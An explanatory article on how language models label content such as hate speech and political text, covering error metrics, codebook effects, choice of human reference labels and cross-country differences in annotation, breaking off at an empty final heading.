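# Bias and fairness in content labelling by language models across languages and cultures

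## How language models label content, and what bias means here

Content labelling, or annotation, means assigning each text in a collection a category or a score under written rules. The category may be "hateful", "toxic", "negative", "left-leaning" or "false", and the texts range from social media posts to parliamentary speeches. People long did this work by hand, or trained a small program on examples that people had labelled. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do much of it, often in many languages at once. Their labels contain errors, as human labels do. The labels are biased when those errors, or the judgements behind the labels, affect some languages, countries, parties or groups differently from others.

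Social scientists count the labels and feed the counts into statistical models. Zaghouani (2026), in *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science*, warns that even small systematic labelling errors can compound in these analyses, so that an apparent political difference between two countries may only reflect how the language model handles their languages. Fact-checkers use labels early on, to identify which statements make a factual claim. *AFaCTA* (2024) used language models to help with this annotation. A claim missed at this stage may never reach a person who could check it. Platforms use labels to decide whether to remove a post or send it to a moderator, so a wrong label can silence users or leave them exposed to harm. According to York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, many platforms were rapidly adopting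 automated moderation in the first weeks of the pandemic in 2020. Culture matters most in grey-area cases such as sarcasm. Running a large model on every post is slow and expensive, and according to Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, platforms typically keep it for these cases, which smaller models misread.

### From a text to a label

To get a label, the user sends the model a prompt that contains the codebook (the written rules) and the text, and asks for one of the permitted answers. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) gave ChatGPT the codebook they had written for their research assistants. Under one of its rules, a tweet is "relevant" if it discusses how platforms or governments regulate online content, and "irrelevant" if it is only an example of moderated content,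 such as a tweet by Donald Trump that Twitter had marked as disputed. They sent each tweet in a new chat so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. The model made mistakes on tweets about the suspension of particular users, a case for which the prompt gave no example.

Codebook prompts have since grown more elaborate. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies using a seven-part template: a role for the model, a definition of the topic, a description of the study and its data, definitions of the categories, classification rules, the wording of the labels, and an instruction to reason step by step. Explicit classification rules increased agreement with human coders far more than techniques such as assigning a role.

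Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, put the whole procedure into one expression:

*ŷ* = *f*(*x*; *C*, *s*)

Here *x* is the text, *C* the codebook, *f* the model together with its prompt, *s* the settings and *ŷ* the resulting label. The settings include the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. With a long codebook, they may also include a retrieval step, in which the model is given only the entries that seem relevant to the text. A change in any of these can change the label. When Gilardi and colleagues ran ChatGPT twice on the same texts, the two runs agreed on 91% of labels at the default temperature and on 97% at a lower one. To repeat the work, an auditor therefore needs to know more than that "GPT" produced the labels.

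Many systems compute a number before they assign a label. The classifier in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a project on screening Bangla-language prompts, estimates the probability that a prompt is unsafe, and the system refuses the prompt if that probability is at least 0.43. A second setting lowers this threshold to 0.35 to catch more unsafe prompts. The system would therefore refuse a prompt scoring 0.40 only under the second setting, even though the classifier's estimate is the same under both. If a prompt falls below the refusal threshold and no category has a probability above 0.55, the system sets it aside for review.

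Thresholds can also hide inside words. Qwen3Guard, a family of safety models from the Chinese company Alibaba, sorts texts into "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe". In strict mode, as the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) explains, "controversial" counts as unsafe, and in loose mode it counts as safe. The choice matters a great deal. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tried the smallest Qwen3Guard model on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote an insult in order to condemn it. In ten of eleven languages it flagged 40–50% of them when only "unsafe" counted, and 78–85% when "controversial" counted too. (Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells harm detection, though they tested only open systems and none of its products.)

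### Word lists, classifiers, general models and guard models

The oldest kind of labelling system is a word list, which flags any post that contains a listed word. Its failures are easy to see. The list that Sabadin and colleagues tested had its Hindi words in Hindi script, but their Hindi test sentences were in Latin letters, as much online Hindi is. The list flagged none of these sentences, so it produced no false alarms in Hindi but also missed every sentence it should have flagged.

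A trained classifier learns from examples. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the usual method: people label thousands of texts as safe or unsafe under a policy, and the classifier learns what the unsafe ones have in common. It never sees the policy, so in practice it applies the labellers' habits, including those nobody wrote down. When the policy changes, the classifier has to be retrained. Platforms still run such classifiers because they are fast and cheap.

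A general model given a codebook needs no such training, which is much of its appeal to researchers. As *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) points out, they would otherwise have to train a separate model for each coding scheme. The model reads the rules each time but may not follow them, because it may rely on what a label's name suggests and ignore the definition supplied. Tai and Li propose testing for this by replacing the names with codes such as "L001", keeping the definitions unchanged, and seeing whether performance drops.

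A guard model, which falls between the two, is a language model that a developer has trained further to judge whether a text is safe, usually a user's request to a chatbot or the chatbot's reply. Generative Qwen3Guard was trained on more than 1.19 million samples, some labelled by people and many by other Qwen models that voted on the answer. Its developers say it supports 119 languages and dialects. However, Chinese and English together make up nearly half of the training data, languages outside the thirteen most common make up less than 6% in total, and the team used machine translation to produce samples in 15 languages. A list of supported languages is therefore weak evidence that a model works equally well in all of them. A guard model also has a built-in policy. Qwen3Guard's category "Politically Sensitive Topics" covers deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events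 or public figures, and a user who wants labels for false political claims adopts that definition by using the model.

Some newer guard models accept rules from the user. *BabelSafe* (2026) presents a small model that returns only a safe-or-unsafe label and a larger one that can also judge a text against supplied rules and give reasons. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also takes a policy along with the text. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which also takes more time and computing power.

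A guard model can do worse than a general model at labelling posts on a social network. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems with the researchers' own hand labels for 1,000 random posts from Bluesky. Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta, caught 42% of the unsafe posts under its own rules and 50% when given Bluesky's policy. The general model from which Meta built it caught 83% with the same policy, and its flags were correct more often (30% of the time, against 16% for the guard model with Bluesky's policy). Fewer than thirty of the 1,000 posts were unsafe, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the general model also did better on another 1,000 posts chosen for their similarity to moderated content, about a third of which were unsafe.

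### Measuring error and agreement

Suppose people label 100 of 1,000 posts as hateful, and a model's labels are compared with these reference labels. The model catches 70 of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 90 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Harmless | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is the share of hateful posts that get through, 30 of 100, or 30%. Many papers report its complement, recall, which is 70%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the model flags, 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 70 of 160, or 44%. F1, which combines precision and recall, is twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.54. Accuracy, the share of all posts labelled correctly, is 88%, but a model that never flagged anything would score 90%.

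Precision depends on how common hate is as well as on how good the model is, so comparing it between languages needs special care. Majumdar and colleagues judged only 2.7% of their random posts unsafe. At that rate, the model in the example would have a precision of about 16%, with the same miss and false-positive rates as before. A model's precision can therefore differ greatly between two languages even when its error rates are the same in both. In *SITO*, a commissioned study of one commercial safety service, Tuzhykov (2026) similarly notes that test sets split evenly between harmful and harmless content overstate precision, because real traffic contains far less harm.

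F1 has a different weakness, which is that it does not show whether a model uses a label too often or too rarely. Tai and Li had a Llama model sort news reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve types of event. For government attacks on civilians, the precision was 0.85 and the recall 0.46, so the model was usually right when it used the label but missed more than half the cases. A researcher who counted the labels in that sample would have found about 54% as many government attacks as the human coders did.

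Unlike these figures, AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful text gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It measures how well the model separates the two kinds of text, but not whether the threshold is well placed. On English messages about gambling harm, the service that Tuzhykov tested had an AUC of 1.000, yet it recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful messages. A better threshold would have fixed that. When AUC is near 0.5, moving the threshold only trades misses for false alarms.

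Two labellers who call almost everything harmless will agree most of the time by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. If two people label 100 posts and disagree on six, alpha is about 0.88 when each calls half the posts hateful, but only about 0.37 when each calls five of them hateful. In four of the 14 studies that Nakamura and colleagues repeated, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and alpha stayed below 0.45 even though the coders agreed on more than 85% of the texts. Zaghouani gives the customary cut-offs as 0.67 for tentative conclusions and 0.80 for firm ones, but when a label is rare, readers should check the raw counts before attributing a low alpha to the coders.

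An "error" in any of these measures is a disagreement with the human reference labels, which may themselves be wrong. Tai and Li reread the disputed texts to distinguish the possible causes. The model may have broken a clear rule, the codebook may be vague or contradictory, or the human label may conflict with the codebook. They cite a codebook on how politicians claim credit for decisions at European summits. Its original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, while outsiders who, like a model, had only the published text reached about 0.43.

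Early claims that models label content better than people rest on comparisons of this kind. In 2023, Gilardi and colleagues found ChatGPT about 25 percentage points more accurate than paid crowd workers, measuring accuracy as agreement with trained annotators. *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages* (Törnberg, 2023) found GPT-4 better than both crowd workers and two political scientists at guessing the party of US senators from 500 tweets. Later evaluations gave mixed results, though Nakamura and colleagues found that recent models agree with careful coders about as often as the coders agree with one another. Gilardi and colleagues left open how well models perform in other languages.

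### Three things called bias

People use the word "bias" for at least three different faults in labels, and a test for one can miss the others entirely.

The simplest kind of bias is lower accuracy in one language than in another. Sabadin and colleagues gave the largest Qwen3Guard model hateful sentences that contain no slurs or insults. It missed 8.6% of them in English and 77.1% in Hindi written in Latin letters. In the Hindi, the model could barely tell hateful sentences from harmless look-alikes (AUC 0.54, compared with 0.84 in English), so a different threshold would hardly have helped. Its developers built it to judge requests to a chatbot, so this was not its intended task. To find such a gap, an auditor needs to compare error rates on comparable texts in each language, using reference labels from people who speak it.

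A model can also be equally accurate across languages, parties or groups while its errors lean in different directions. This is a form of differential error, which is error whose rate or direction depends on whom or what the text concerns. For example, if a model labels 500 posts about each of two parties, 200 of them hostile in both cases, it might get 50 wrong for each party. For the first party, it marks 40 friendly posts as hostile and misses 10 hostile ones. For the second, it marks 10 friendly posts as hostile and misses 40 hostile ones. Accuracy is 90% for both, so comparing accuracy would not reveal the problem. But the model labels 230 posts about the first party as hostile and only 170 about the second, and a researcher using those labels would conclude that the first party receives about a third more abuse. An auditor can detect this by comparing the false-positive and miss rates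 for the two parties. A swap test, which changes only the party's name in a text and checks whether the label changes, can show whether the name itself is responsible.

Applying the same threshold to every language can be enough to make a classifier flag content more readily in one language than in another. Sabadin and colleagues ran a multilingual toxicity classifier at a threshold of 0.5. It missed 54% of the slur-free hate in French and 25% in Portuguese, but flagged 42% of the harmless look-alikes in French and 58% in Portuguese. It ranked the sentences poorly in both languages. The biggest difference between the languages was in the level of the scores, with a typical harmless sentence scoring 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese.

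A model's labels can also lean the same way for everyone, which distorts totals but need not favour any group. Kath and colleagues report that some older model families mark too few texts as abusive, while others, trained to be cautious, mark too many. Törnberg's test showed a uniform lean of this sort. Half the tweets came from Republicans, but GPT-4, the experts and the crowd workers all guessed "Democrat" too often. A lean harms a comparison when it varies across the things being compared.

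The third fault concerns judgement. Where communities disagree about what is hateful, a model's labels may follow one community's view, and error rates cannot reveal this until someone decides whose view counts as correct. In the French portion of the same tests, for example, the test suite classes the look-alikes as harmless, but the native speakers who labelled them when the suite was built called 55% of them hateful. A model that flags those sentences is wrong by the suite's standard, even though it agrees with the annotators. Testing for this kind of bias requires collecting labels from each community, keeping them separate, and checking which community's labels the model's match most closely.

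One of these faults can also hide another. Sabadin and colleagues describe work by Sap and others, who found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets "offensive" if they were in African American English. When the researchers told human annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators became significantly less likely to call it offensive, so part of the bias was already in the human labels. A model that reproduced the original labels perfectly would have no misses or false positives for any dialect when measured against them, but it would still flag too many harmless tweets by Black Americans.

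## Choosing the human labels to compare against

An auditor has to choose the human reference labels first, because every error rate is calculated against them. Any disagreement with those labels counts as the model's mistake, even when the human labeller is wrong or the text and the codebook allow both readings.

Tai and Li reread five to ten disputed texts for each type of error and found that some of the human labels were inconsistent. In the Pakistani news reports, their Llama model had seemed to miss more than half of the government attacks on civilians. But some reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses were labelled as attacks on civilians, while nearly identical reports were labelled as attacks on armed groups. Some of the apparent misses are therefore not evidence against the model.

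### How often people and models agree

Nakamura and colleagues compared human and model labels without assuming that either set was right. They took one yes-or-no concept, such as negative campaigning, and 100 random texts from each of 14 political science studies. The three researchers and thirteen models, from Mistral 7B (released in May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), labelled the texts. The researchers worked separately and did not discuss hard cases. The models and researchers used the same codebooks, which the researchers had reconstructed from the published articles with some help from GPT-5.5.

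Agreement among the three human labellers ranged from an alpha of 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02, no better than chance, for emotive rhetoric. In the seven studies where they agreed more, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B, the oldest, had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven studies, the labellers' average alpha was 0.28, and the same models had alphas between 0.29 and 0.44 with them. When people disagree this much about a task, a model's low score is weak evidence that it is bad at the task.

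The models also disagreed with people more often on the texts that people disagreed about. The researchers held back one person's label at a time and checked whether the other two people agreed. In the more reliable studies, the models matched the held-back label about 89% of the time when the other two agreed and 66% when they did not. With three coders and a yes-or-no label, the held-back label is always the majority label when the other two disagree. So on texts that split the coders, the models matched the majority about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for random guessing.

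Experts also disagreed with one another. Five specialists labelled 20 texts from one of two studies, and they agreed 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed most, but 60% of the time where the models agreed least. The researchers also recruited 165 American crowd workers, but they were a poor substitute for careful coders. On the texts from those two studies where the models agreed most, crowd workers matched the three researchers' labels 66% of the time, compared with 96% for the models.

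The experiment cannot show that models and people are equivalent across cultures, which seriously limits its use for an audit across languages. All three coders were doctoral students at Harvard, and all the crowd workers were in the United States, so the data cannot reveal whether people in Kenya or Indonesia would read the same texts differently. The coders also had no training. A trained team would probably agree more, which would make the test harder for the models.

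### How definitions and codebooks change the labels

Better rules remove some disagreement between coders. For the task of deciding whether a text discusses an adversary's domestic politics, Nakamura and colleagues wrote a new codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three human coders rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached 0.54 to 0.64 with them. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the more detailed instructions. Higher agreement does not always mean better labels. A rule that all unclear texts count as negative would make coders agree more often, but the labels might no longer measure the intended concept.

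The choice of definition can matter much more than its wording. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) gave three recent models the same texts with four or five rival definitions of each concept, all drawn from published codebooks and studies. They counted how many labels changed when they swapped one definition for another. Since any rewording can change some labels, they also counted the changes when they paraphrased some of the definitions without changing their rules.

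| Concept | Labels changed by a rival definition | Labels changed by a paraphrase | Texts labelled as cases of the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5–47.1% | 5.6–12.0% | 5.5–72.0% |
| Assassination | 40.3–53.7% | 11.7–15.2% | 13.4–68.0% |
| Terrorism | 22.1–41.1% | 10.9–13.9% | 8.7–52.5% |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9–30.4% | 7.6–11.8% | 13.8–46.8% |
| Fake news | 14.3–61.0% | 4.9–22.2% | 0.0–2.8% |
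| Hate speech | 2.9–5.0% | 1.4–2.2% | 0.3–3.3% |

The ranges cover the three models, and those in the last column also cover all the definitions. One text described about a dozen people protesting outside a high school. All three models counted it as a protest when the definition required at least three participants and rejected it when the definition required at least fifty, giving the minimum as their reason. The researchers deliberately included many borderline cases of protest and assassination, so ordinary samples would probably show smaller changes. The figure for fake news was 61% partly because the texts were single sentences that lacked the facts some definitions require, and because one model gave nearly all of them the same label, which changed from definition to definition.

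Hate speech labels look stable across definitions only because the models found so little hate speech. Gemma, one of the three models, labelled about 2 of the 600 texts (0.3%) as hateful with one definition and about 17 (2.8%) with another. A researcher counting hateful posts would get very different counts from the two definitions, although almost all the labels stayed the same. The texts were in English and Spanish, so the effect in other languages is unknown.

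The models in this experiment could also answer that a text did not contain enough information. They did so for 8.6–63.2% of the protest texts, depending on the model and the definition. Many benchmarks allow only "yes" or "no", so whoever builds one has to decide how to treat such texts. An auditor should look for that decision, because it can change the totals more than the choice of model does.

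A model that responds to a definition may still rely on the category's name. Mamaev and colleagues cite *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, in which a fuller codebook raised the average F1 across categories from 0.457 to 0.633. That study also paired the category names with the wrong definitions, and every method then scored below 0.20 on weighted F1.

People's ratings also change with the definition they are given, though usually less than models' ratings do. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, asked 354 Americans to rate news articles from 1 to 6 for four kinds of bias. For each kind, a participant saw one of three definitions, in a short or a long version. The average rating for linguistic bias was 3.77 when the definition concerned word choice, 3.40 when it concerned grammar that shifts responsibility, and 2.97 when it concerned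 demeaning labels. The long versions, which added explanation and examples, made little difference. Four models rated the same articles, and in nearly every comparison their ratings changed about 1.3 to 4 times as much as the human ratings.

The ratings of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also correlated much more closely with each other (0.73–0.82) than model ratings did with human ratings (0.26–0.51). Part of this gap is noise, because most combinations of article and definition had only one human rater. Even so, the gap is a reason to be cautious about Nakamura and colleagues' advice to use disagreement between models to find texts that need human review, because that method will miss any text that all the models misread in the same way.

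Detailed rules do not always make annotators agree more. Wessel and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Ross and others in which giving annotators a definition of hate speech did not improve their agreement. Revising a rule can also help one model and harm another. Tai and Li tried to fix errors by Google's Gemma by clarifying a rule on how politicians share credit. On new texts, Gemma's F1 for that category rose by 0.044 and Llama's fell by 0.029. Anyone who revises a codebook therefore has to retest every model that will use it.

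### Options for the human standard

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes annotator disagreement caused by inattention or unclear guidelines, which a project should fix, from disagreement inherent in the task, which it should record. The amount of each kind that auditors expect is a good guide to which human labels they should use as the standard.

Trained native speakers who apply one codebook are the best choice for testing whether a model follows the same rules equally well in every language. Because the rules are constant, a difference in error rates is easier to attribute to the model. Training helps a great deal, as the European summit codebook showed. But in training, coders settle doubtful cases among themselves, and the model doesn't receive those decisions unless someone writes them into the codebook. Nakamura and colleagues left out training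 for this reason. Experience and long instructions don't guarantee agreement. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) reports on professional annotators whose guidelines for one task ran to about 27,500 characters. At least four of them chose the same label for only 45% of the items, though the texts were also long. A single codebook also applies one definition everywhere, so coders can follow it correctly and still produce labels that most people in their country would reject.

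A majority vote among a country's annotators is the natural standard for testing whether a model follows the prevailing judgement there. It gives one label per text, so evaluators can still calculate the usual miss and false-positive rates. However, it hides the views of minorities within the country. Korn and Welty (2026) point out in *Building better AI benchmarks* that a majority label is the same whether the vote was close or lopsided. In SBIC, a dataset of biased and offensive posts, 80% of the annotators identified as white. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) found that 17.4% of the Black annotators had opposed the final label at least once, compared with 12% of the white ones.

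A majority label can also depend heavily on one person. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* reports that a single annotator contributed to about 28% of the final labels in HateXplain, a widely used hate-speech dataset. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports only moderate agreement among the dataset's annotators, with a chance-corrected score of 0.46.

Keeping all the votes avoids these losses. The auditor then compares the share of people who chose each label with the model's probabilities, or with its answers over several runs. One measure is total variation. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) calculates it by adding up the differences for each label and averaging over the texts, so a perfect match scores 0. If 60% of annotators call a post hateful and the model gives that label a probability of 90%, the differences are 0.3 for "hateful" and 0.3 for "not hateful", which total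 0.6. A comparison with the majority vote would count the model as correct.

The votes can also show whether a split follows group lines. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, use a polarisation score that is near 0 when ratings cluster around one value and near 1 when they form two equally strong clusters. In their simulated example of a misogynistic comment, the score is 0.62 for all annotators but 0.10 among women and 0.37 among men, so much of the split is between the sexes. In four real datasets, race and gender explained some of the polarisation, but unevenly. Black annotators disagreed with the rest in two datasets and in another were slightly more divided among themselves. The researchers also warn against pooling the ratings of different comments, because if women object to one comment and men to another, the pooled ratings can hide both splits.

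A platform's written policy is the right standard for checking whether its system enforces its own rules. Annotators then judge whether a post breaks the policy, regardless of their own opinion of the post. Wessel and colleagues cite work by Röttger and others (2022) showing that asking annotators for their own view and asking them to apply a rule produce fundamentally different hate-speech datasets from the same texts. An auditor should therefore never compare languages using annotators' own views in one and policy judgments in another. Several coders are still needed, because people have to interpret the policy. A model can also match a policy perfectly while most users in some country find its decisions wrong. Collecting local votes on the same posts can show whether the fault lies in the model or in the policy.

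### How many coders each language needs

Small panels make texts look less controversial than they are. Suppose a fifth of a language's speakers would call a certain post hateful. Three coders chosen at random would be unanimous about it 52% of the time, ten coders 11%, and twenty about 1%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) raises the same problem for entropy, a common measure of how divided the votes are, which is biased when calculated from few annotations.

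*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) used data with 100 human judgements per item on whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained on about 10 judgements per item matched the spread of votes almost as well as they ever did, but they needed 20 to 50 to learn which items divide people. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that estimates of polarisation improved little beyond 20 annotators per comment, whereas many datasets have three to five. Their evidence for larger panels comes almost entirely from ratings of chatbot conversations.

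Pandita and colleagues asked how to divide a fixed budget between more texts and more coders per text. They simulated comparisons of two models using patterns from real datasets, including one of offensiveness ratings from 21 countries. For that dataset, comparing the models by majority vote took 2,500 labels to detect the difference reliably and worked best with two coders per text. Comparing full distributions took only 1,000 labels and gave the clearest result with 140 coders per text. But 1,000 labels at 140 per text cover only seven texts, far too few to represent what people post in a country. The estimate of the difference between the models was most precise with seven coders per text, which leaves room for about 140 texts. For an auditor who wants to know the size of a gap, seven coders per text is therefore the better guide.

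These results suggest using at least three trained coders per language to check whether people interpret the codebook the same way. Comparing a model with the spread of local opinion takes about ten per text, and finding out which texts divide people, or which groups disagree, takes about twenty. These numbers are starting points, since none of the three studies calculated them separately for each language.

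The larger panel needs to label only a sample of the texts, which should be random because using only disputed texts would overstate how much people disagree. With 500 texts in a language, an auditor could have three coders label all of them and seventeen more label a sample of 100. That comes to 3,200 labels, compared with 10,000 if twenty people labelled everything. Even the minimum of three coders is expensive for a large comparison. *Measuring Negative Campaigning across Languages with Large Language Models* (2025) covers 19 countries, and three coders for each would mean 57 people.

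### One coder per country

If a study hires only one native speaker per country to save money, nobody can separate the country's judgement from that person's, because individual coders differ widely in how readily they apply a label. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator marked 66.7% of the items as stigmatising, while two experienced ones marked 30.0% and 24.7%. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), four coders looked for straw-man arguments in the same 151 items and found between 7 and 42.

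Suppose two countries had the same texts, but the only coder for the first was the new annotator in the stigma project, who marked 66.7% as stigmatising, and the only coder for the second was the colleague who marked 30.0%. The first country would seem to have more than twice as much stigma. A model that reproduced the colleague's labels exactly would make no errors in the second country. In the first, it would miss at least 55% of the texts labelled stigmatising, because it would flag only 30% of all the texts. An auditor would report a large bias against the first country that came entirely from the choice of coder.

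More texts would not solve this. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found in a case study that much of the disagreement between annotators came from lasting differences in how strict they were, so a strict coder is likely to stay strict over thousands of texts. A second coder from the same country would reveal such a difference, but it would take a third to begin to show which coder is unusual. If a country has only one coder, the auditor can still report how often the model agrees with that person, but should leave the country out of comparisons with other countries.

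## Testing which countries' judgements the labels match

An auditor can test which country's judgements a model's labels match by using panels of coders in several countries. The panels label the same texts under the same definition, and the majority label in each panel is taken as that country's view. The auditor then has the model label the texts, without naming any country, and calculates how often its labels match each panel's majority labels.

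Only the texts on which two countries disagree can tell them apart. Where both panels chose the same label, the model is either right about both or wrong about both. If countries A and B disagree on a share *d* of the texts, and the model matches A on a share *p* of those, the difference in accuracy is

*gap* = *d*(2*p* − 1)

If countries A and B disagree on 20% of posts, and the model matches A on 65% of those posts and B on the rest, its accuracy is 6 percentage points higher against A's labels than against B's. A small gap over the whole dataset can therefore come from a marked tilt towards one country on the disputed posts.

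Noise in the human labels can produce a gap of the same size. Suppose a model matches the prevailing view in each country for 90% of texts. Careful coders in country A produce a majority label that reflects the prevailing view for 95% of texts, while hurried coders in country B do so for 85%. If the coders' mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the model will match A's labels 86% of the time and B's 78%. Auditors should therefore repeat the comparison on texts where each panel was unanimous. Mistaken majority labels are rarer among those texts, so the gap should shrink if noise caused it.

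### How far countries disagree

An auditor can learn something from the test only if the panels differ more than any two groups of people would. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, checked this with CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 English posts. They took 980 posts from the SBIC dataset, which come mainly from American users, and collected 150 each from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa by searching for hateful words that local people had suggested. Five people in each of those four countries and five in the United States then labelled every post as hate or not.

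All five countries gave the same label to only 56.2% of the posts. Australia and Britain agreed most often (83.7%), and Singapore and South Africa least often (74.0%). To test whether nationality mattered, the researchers pooled the 25 labels for each post, then 100,000 times drew two random groups of five and compared their majority labels. The random groups agreed on about 81% of posts, with very little variation, so Singapore and South Africa disagreed far more than chance would explain. Two of the researchers also reviewed 400 disputed posts, and the most common reason they found for the disagreement was that people read sarcasm differently.

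Countries that speak different languages disagreed somewhat more about memes. In *Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024), at least five native speakers in each of the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China labelled 300 memes, with captions translated from English into the local language. On average, two countries agreed on 74% of the memes, compared with 79% for random groups, and the United States and India agreed on only 67%. One caption, "just in time for new year in cologne", counted as hateful only in Germany, where New Year's Eve 2015 in Cologne had led to about 1,200 criminal complaints, nearly half of them for sexual offences. Translation errors were a minor cause of disagreement. Seven people with ties to both the United States and India explained why those two countries had disagreed, and language errors made up about 5% of the reasons they gave.

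Still, where people live is a weak guide to how any one of them will rate a text. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate the offensiveness of 4,554 English comments, with at least three raters per comment from each of eight world regions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement within regions ranged from 0.09 to 0.14, hardly higher than agreement between people from different regions (0.09 to 0.11). The researchers also sorted the raters into six groups by their answers to a questionnaire on moral values such as loyalty and purity. Agreement within one of these groups was 0.18, higher than in any region, but within another it was only 0.07.

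Raters would probably agree more on ordinary comments, because the researchers chose half of the study's comments for having divided earlier raters. All the participants read English well, so the Brazilian and Egyptian panels are weak evidence about Brazilians and Egyptians who don't. Raters in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose "I don't understand this message" about 6% of the time, and those in sub-Saharan Africa about 2%. The study dropped those answers, as most projects do. If people in some countries guess instead of choosing that option, their guesses stay in the data as noise.

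### Which countries' labels the models matched

Lee and colleagues tested five models on CREHate, using ten versions of the prompt. The two GPT models were the most accurate overall, and their average accuracy against each country's labels was as follows.

| | United States | Britain | Australia | South Africa | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.6% | 79.7% | 78.0% | 78.0% | 74.7% |
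| GPT-3.5 | 70.6% | 72.5% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 71.9% |

GPT-4 matched the American labels best and the Singaporean ones worst. No two countries disagreed on more than 26% of the posts, so by the formula above, GPT-4 must have matched the American label on at least 61% of the posts where the United States and Singapore differed. Lee and colleagues conclude that GPT models fit the core English-speaking countries best. This is only partly true of GPT-3.5, which matched Singapore better than the United States.

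Noisy labels do not seem to explain GPT-4's gap, although the Singaporean coders agreed with one another less (alpha 0.34) than the Americans did (0.46). On posts where a country's own coders all agreed, GPT-4 matched 95.3% of the American labels and 87.1% of the Singaporean ones, so the gap grew from 6 points to 8. The gap could also arise because the Singaporeans were unanimous about different posts, which may have been harder for a model, or because the researchers recruited the two panels through different companies, which may attract different kinds of people. A stricter test would use only posts on which both panels were unanimous but chose opposite labels. Such posts are rare, so the test would need a much larger dataset.

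GPT-4 may also have been trained on some of the SBIC labels, which had been public since 2020 and came from people in the United States and Canada. That would naturally make it match Americans better. It cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 also matched the Americans better than the Singaporeans on the 600 newly collected posts, by 4.7 points compared with 6.8 on the SBIC posts. GPT-4 was less accurate on the new posts in general. Against South African labels, for example, its accuracy was 80.6% on the SBIC posts and 73.8% on the new ones. An audit that uses only American posts can therefore overstate how well a model will do elsewhere, even if local people label them.

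The tilt towards American labels was more consistent in Multi3Hate. Bui and colleagues tested five models that can read images, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on the memes in all five languages, with and without the caption typed out in the prompt. In 42 of the 50 combinations of model, language and prompt, the model matched the American labels best. The 50 results are not independent, since they share the same five models and 300 memes. The memes also came from a mainly English-language website. Some of the gaps were large. With English memes, GPT-4o matched 75.8% of the American labels and 63.1% of the Indian ones, so it matched the American label on about 69% of the memes where the two countries differed.

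Writing the instructions in a country's main language did not help the models match that country's labels. With German instructions, GPT-4o matched the German labels 0.3 points more often and Qwen2-VL, a Chinese model, 0.7 points less often, but neither change was statistically significant. Both models still matched American labels better than German ones, so an auditor cannot assume that a model prompted in German applies German standards.

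These results describe models from 2023 and 2024, which their developers have since replaced. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) used CREHate and D3CODE to test whether the newer Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano could predict the ratings of particular cultural groups on request. Neither did so reliably. This test does not show which country's labels a current model matches by default, so an audit would need to run the comparison again rather than assume the model shares GPT-4's American tilt.

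### Telling leniency from a shared view

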